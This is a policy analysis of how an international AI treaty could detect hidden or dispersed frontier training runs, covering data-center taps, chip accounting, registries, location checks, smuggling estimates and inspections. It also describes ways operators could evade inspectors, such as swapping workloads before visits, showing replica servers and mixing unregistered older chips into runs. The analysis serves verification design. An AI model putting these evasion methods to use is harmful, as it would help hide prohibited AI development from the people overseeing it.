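Random checks are much better at finding dispersal than relocation. Suppose the 38,000-chip site sends 114 Gbit/s for 90 days, or about 111,000 terabytes, and each record covers the same amount of data. Updates sent at 4 Gbit/s would make up 3.5% of that traffic, so 100 random checks would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. A single checkpoint would make up only 0.013%, and even 3,200 checks would miss it two times out of three. Inspectors looking for relocation would do better to examine every very large transfer.

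Cankaya expects taps on a site's outer lines to cost less than 0.01% of the data center's cost. For 200,000 chips, the parts would cost about $885,000 even if the traffic were a hundred times heavier than estimated. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trading.

Taps inside the building cost more because the chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. Cankaya estimates that taps on the links to storage would cost 0.3% to 0.5% of the data center's cost. These taps would show which models the chips load and when the chips save checkpoints, so they could reveal a run leaving one site and starting at the next. Taps on the optical links between groups of chips would cost another 0.2% to 1.5% and could record only random samples.

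Baker and colleagues think tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult, and tapping those between servers would be easier but less informative. A tap placed too far from the chips can miss a run. Some of Google's chip groups contain more than 9,000 processors, and Cankaya warns that a whole frontier run could take place inside one group without sending data through a tap between groups.

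Engineers have built prototypes of physical taps, but the full hashing device still needs testing in hardware. The design also assumes that every path out of the building passes through a tap, so guards would still have to search for drives, and inspectors would have to check regularly for additional cables and transmitters. Taps can't help at an undeclared site until inspectors know it exists.

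## Can counting chips and questioning staff find what a visit misses?

Moving a training run to another building doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and spreading it over many buildings usually increases that number. In Rahman's simulation, an evader needs 544 chips at 34 small sites to match about 200 of the same chips in one cluster. So inspectors who knew how many chips exist, who has them and what each has been doing wouldn't have to guess where a run is on the day of a visit. They would need a nearly complete list of chips and trustworthy records of their use, and they have neither today.

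### Accounting for every chip's time

Compute accounting is the search for chip-hours that an operator can't explain. It has to cover all the operator's sites, because a run that moves between them may leave too few unexplained chip-hours at each one to prove anything.

Suppose a company has two declared sites with 500 H100s each. It starts a prohibited training run at site A, while its customers' work fills site B. The company swaps the two sites' work just before inspectors visit A on day 11 of a 30-day month, and again just before they visit B on day 21. Both times, the inspectors find chips serving customers. The table shows the month's accounts.

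| Chip-hours | Site A | Site B | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 360,000 | 360,000 | 720,000 |
| Customers' work | 120,000 | 240,000 | 360,000 |
| Unexplained | 240,000 | 120,000 | 360,000 |
| Largest run that fits the gap | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The two sites' gaps are large enough for a run above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP only when combined. The company could try to close the combined gap by recording the same customers' work at both sites or by inventing customers. Inspectors would therefore have to compare its records with evidence from other people, such as the customers' own bills, and rerun a sample of the recorded jobs.

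In a large fleet of chips, errors in honest records could still hide a run. With a 2% margin of error, the company above could attribute only 14,400 of its 360,000 missing chip-hours to error. But in a country with a million H100s, 2% of a month's capacity is 14.4 million chip-hours, enough for about 50 runs of 10^24 FLOP. The trillion-parameter example run would still exceed that margin, because it occupies 38,000 chips for three months, or 3.8% of the country's capacity. Compute accounting is therefore much better at enforcing a limit near the frontier than one as low as the draft treaty's.

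Power meters alone can't make the accounts accurate enough. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that hidden computation equal to about 6% of a machine's capacity can go undetected in power readings, even when the verifier can rerun the declared work under favorable conditions.

### Listing the chips

A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or retire an AI chip. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. The registry could start at the factories, because very few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a declared data center, although only three of the eight proposals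 include factory inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking of new chips to work, partly because the parties could halt production if tracking failed.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Scher and colleagues propose that owners gather them in declared, monitored sites, which is known as consolidation. Governments could buy the chips, or owners could keep them in a monitored building. Governments could also buy and destroy broken chips so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

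American authorities don't have such a list even for the chips they control most closely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department's export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are at a site now. Only one category of approved foreign data centers has to keep inventories and report them twice a year.

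Serial numbers can also mislead inspectors. In a 2026 case, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors nonworking replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already left. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the machines work and to examine the labels for signs of tampering.

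### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can help prove its location by answering a message from a trusted server at a known place. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometers away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

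Normal network delays make the result less precise, so this method is better at telling countries apart than neighboring buildings. It also can't detect relocation directly, because the run moves while the chips stay where they are. It is useful for keeping the registry accurate. Rahman notes that if many chips stopped responding, the authorities would know something was wrong.

Avellar and Grunewald rate delay checks as highly effective and think governments could introduce them within about a year, using signing functions that chips already have. But the checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. An auditor could check those by asking the owner to return a few, chosen at random, at short notice.

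Rahman is less optimistic about chips already in use, because many of them lack the firmware needed for such checks or for offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless an authority regularly renews its permit. This gap would last as long as the older chips remain useful, and evaders would have good reason to use them. A single run can combine different types of chips, so an operator could train on registered chips and add hidden older ones to push the run past the limit.

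US law may soon require location checks. The proposed Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose signal-based checks, company declarations or inspections. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed it at that point.

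The chip industry's American trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the location-check requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

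The Chip Security Act would do less for an AI treaty than for export control. It covers only chips abroad, but China would also want to know about chips in American data centers. The bill also allows for "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could remove incriminating equipment before a predictable visit.

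At the end of November, Nvidia said that some overseas AI cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify which chips they have and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. The software gives only an approximate location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

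### Smuggled chips and gaming cards

Smuggling under existing export controls shows how many chips a control system can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Public allegations of diverted or missing chips add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling. It then combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of dealers in China and the volumes they sell. The central figure is only a rough guide because it depends heavily on the assumed detection rate.

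Those chips could supply 17 runs the size of the example at once. Their presence in China violates American export law, but China could lawfully declare them under a future treaty. The United States would have difficulty checking whether China had declared them all, because American sales records would list many of them as being elsewhere.

One of the cases also shows how counting can expose a gap. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The counts don't show where the other roughly 50,000 went. Nobody has proved that they reached China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

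At the draft treaty's low limits, even a perfect registry of AI chips would not be enough. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s. In Rahman's simulation, 32 H100s at two sites can pass 10^24 FLOP within two years. A verifier would have to track ordinary consumer electronics to rule out such a run. However, gaming cards have less memory and would be harder to use for a large model.

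### The memory threshold

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents originally counted only computing power, which left a loophole for chips that are slow but have a lot of memory. Fifty A100s compute slightly more slowly than 16 H100s, so they could stay unregistered, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s.

Each site in a DiLoCo run normally has to hold a full replica of the model, so a site's memory limits the model's size. According to Rahman, the original rule allowed an unregistered site to hold a model of up to 240 billion parameters. In 2026, MIRI added a second threshold that also requires registration for any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which reduces the largest model to about 91 billion parameters. The site with 50 A100s could keep only 16 of them without registering.

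The evader then has to either train a smaller model on too much text or split a larger one between sites, and both are inefficient. Most small users would be unaffected, since a research workstation or a standard server with eight H100s is well below the threshold.

MIRI and Rahman agree that the change would force an evader to use about five times as many sites, but give different figures for the added cost. MIRI wrote in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman later put the increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Rahman's figure is easier to interpret because it refers to a run of a stated size.

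Either way, the extra cost would hardly deter a state. A 50% increase would raise the cost of Rahman's 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to about $46 million. A bigger problem would be running about 170 sites instead of 34, each with its own premises, power supply and maintenance. The amendment makes no difference to an operator who already breaks the original rule by hiding 1,000 chips at each site.

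### Staff, money and resident inspectors

A larger network also requires more people, any of whom might report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting the run. With 30 staff, the chance that at least one reports it would be 26% (1 − 0.99^30). With 340 staff, two for each of 170 sites, it would be 97%. An operator could lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and telling technicians only that they were installing ordinary servers. Far fewer people would need to know about a run that moved between two existing sites.

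MIRI says it is impossible to guarantee that nobody would report a secret network, but the network it describes has tens of thousands of sites. A network that large is realistic only for the largest runs. Even Rahman's 10^26 FLOP case has 4,706 sites before the memory threshold, and the cheaper runs need a few dozen.

Whistleblower programs work without new hardware and could start immediately. Under a US bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, people who report illegal chip exports would receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and protection from retaliation. Credible reports would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days. The Senate passed the bill in 2026 and sent it to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill doesn't cover prohibited training runs, and Rahman proposes a parallel program for those.

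Investigators can also track spending. Banks already look for customers who split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid reporting rules, and Rahman argues that authorities could look for split chip purchases in the same way. This should work well against a private developer who spends $441 million, Rahman's estimate for a dispersed run at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B. It would be less effective against the 10^24 FLOP run, which costs $1.6 million, an amount a large company could easily include in its normal equipment budget.

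Inspectors could also work inside AI companies permanently. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, calls this Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have physical access to each other's leading AI companies and could read, but not change, their code, internal messages, work logs and records of chip use. They could also question employees and use AI systems to search the records. Because they would follow a project through its staff and records, they would still see a training run that moved to another building.

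The commentary argues that companies already collect most of this information, so the inspections would need no new technology. Companies would probably object to giving a rival country their trade secrets, but the commentary replies that they would lose little because states can already steal those secrets through insiders and cyberattacks. This is plausible for some research results, but letting a rival government read every internal message would still be a large concession.

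Resident inspectors would also learn little about a secret project that used separate staff and chips. The commentary proposes looking for such projects by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing capacity that companies declare. Whole-Lab Inspection therefore still depends on an accurate count of chips.

### Why states are harder to catch

Rahman rates how well the main measures would work if governments introduced them. These ratings are judgments, not test results.

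| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium |

A private group has to buy its chips from sellers who keep records, and it has to pay through banks that the authorities can question. A state can organize smuggling, make chips in its own factories, and pay for them from a secret budget. A reward program in another country can't easily reach the state's employees, who may face severe punishment for talking. The memory threshold gets the same rating in both cases, perhaps because it makes a dispersed run less efficient whoever operates it.

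### How many chips could stay hidden

Researchers disagree about how serious the threat from hidden chips is. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz offer the most reassuring view. They told Transformer in 2025 that only around a dozen companies owned enough data center capacity to train frontier models, even across several locations. Governments could therefore track these companies' purchases without watching every building. The Transformer article also argued that secret sites would need conspicuous new fiber connections. Low-communication training has weakened that argument, but the point about ownership still holds for private developers.

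Baker and colleagues and MIRI both rely on several checks, so that if a run escapes one, another will probably catch it. If six independent checks each missed half of all violations, only 1.6% would escape all six. However, some of the checks would fail together. A smuggled chip that never entered the registry would also escape consolidation and location checks, so the registry and these two checks protect less against a hidden stock of chips than three independent checks would. Whistleblowers and intelligence services are more valuable against a hidden stock because they don't depend on the registry.

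Scher and Thiergart are more worried about states. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, so they recommend tracking chips instead of data centers. Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured that even a classified government program would probably have bought its chips through channels that left records.

The best available estimate of how many chips could be hidden is very rough. Of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed the other 4.5 million to China as a whole (1.12 million) and to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners (3.36 million). Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.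 This million is not an estimate of how many chips anyone is hiding, and it may include some of the smuggled chips, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

A state would need only a small part of that million. Eight hidden sites with 5,000 H100s each would have 40,000 chips, slightly more than the example run uses. If dispersal reduced their efficiency to 0.6, as in Rahman's seven-site case, they could finish the run in about five months. A verifier relying on counting alone would have to account for all but 0.2% of the world's AI chips to rule this out.

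The verifier could also look for the buildings, but this gets harder as they get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

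These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) say such a site would more likely be underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building than on the seabed. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but outsiders can't judge how small.

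The evidence supports Heim and Pilz's confidence about private developers, but not about a state that has prepared in advance. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, no one could add to a hidden stock after an agreement began. A state that wanted hidden chips would have to acquire them beforehand, and long negotiations would give it time to do so.
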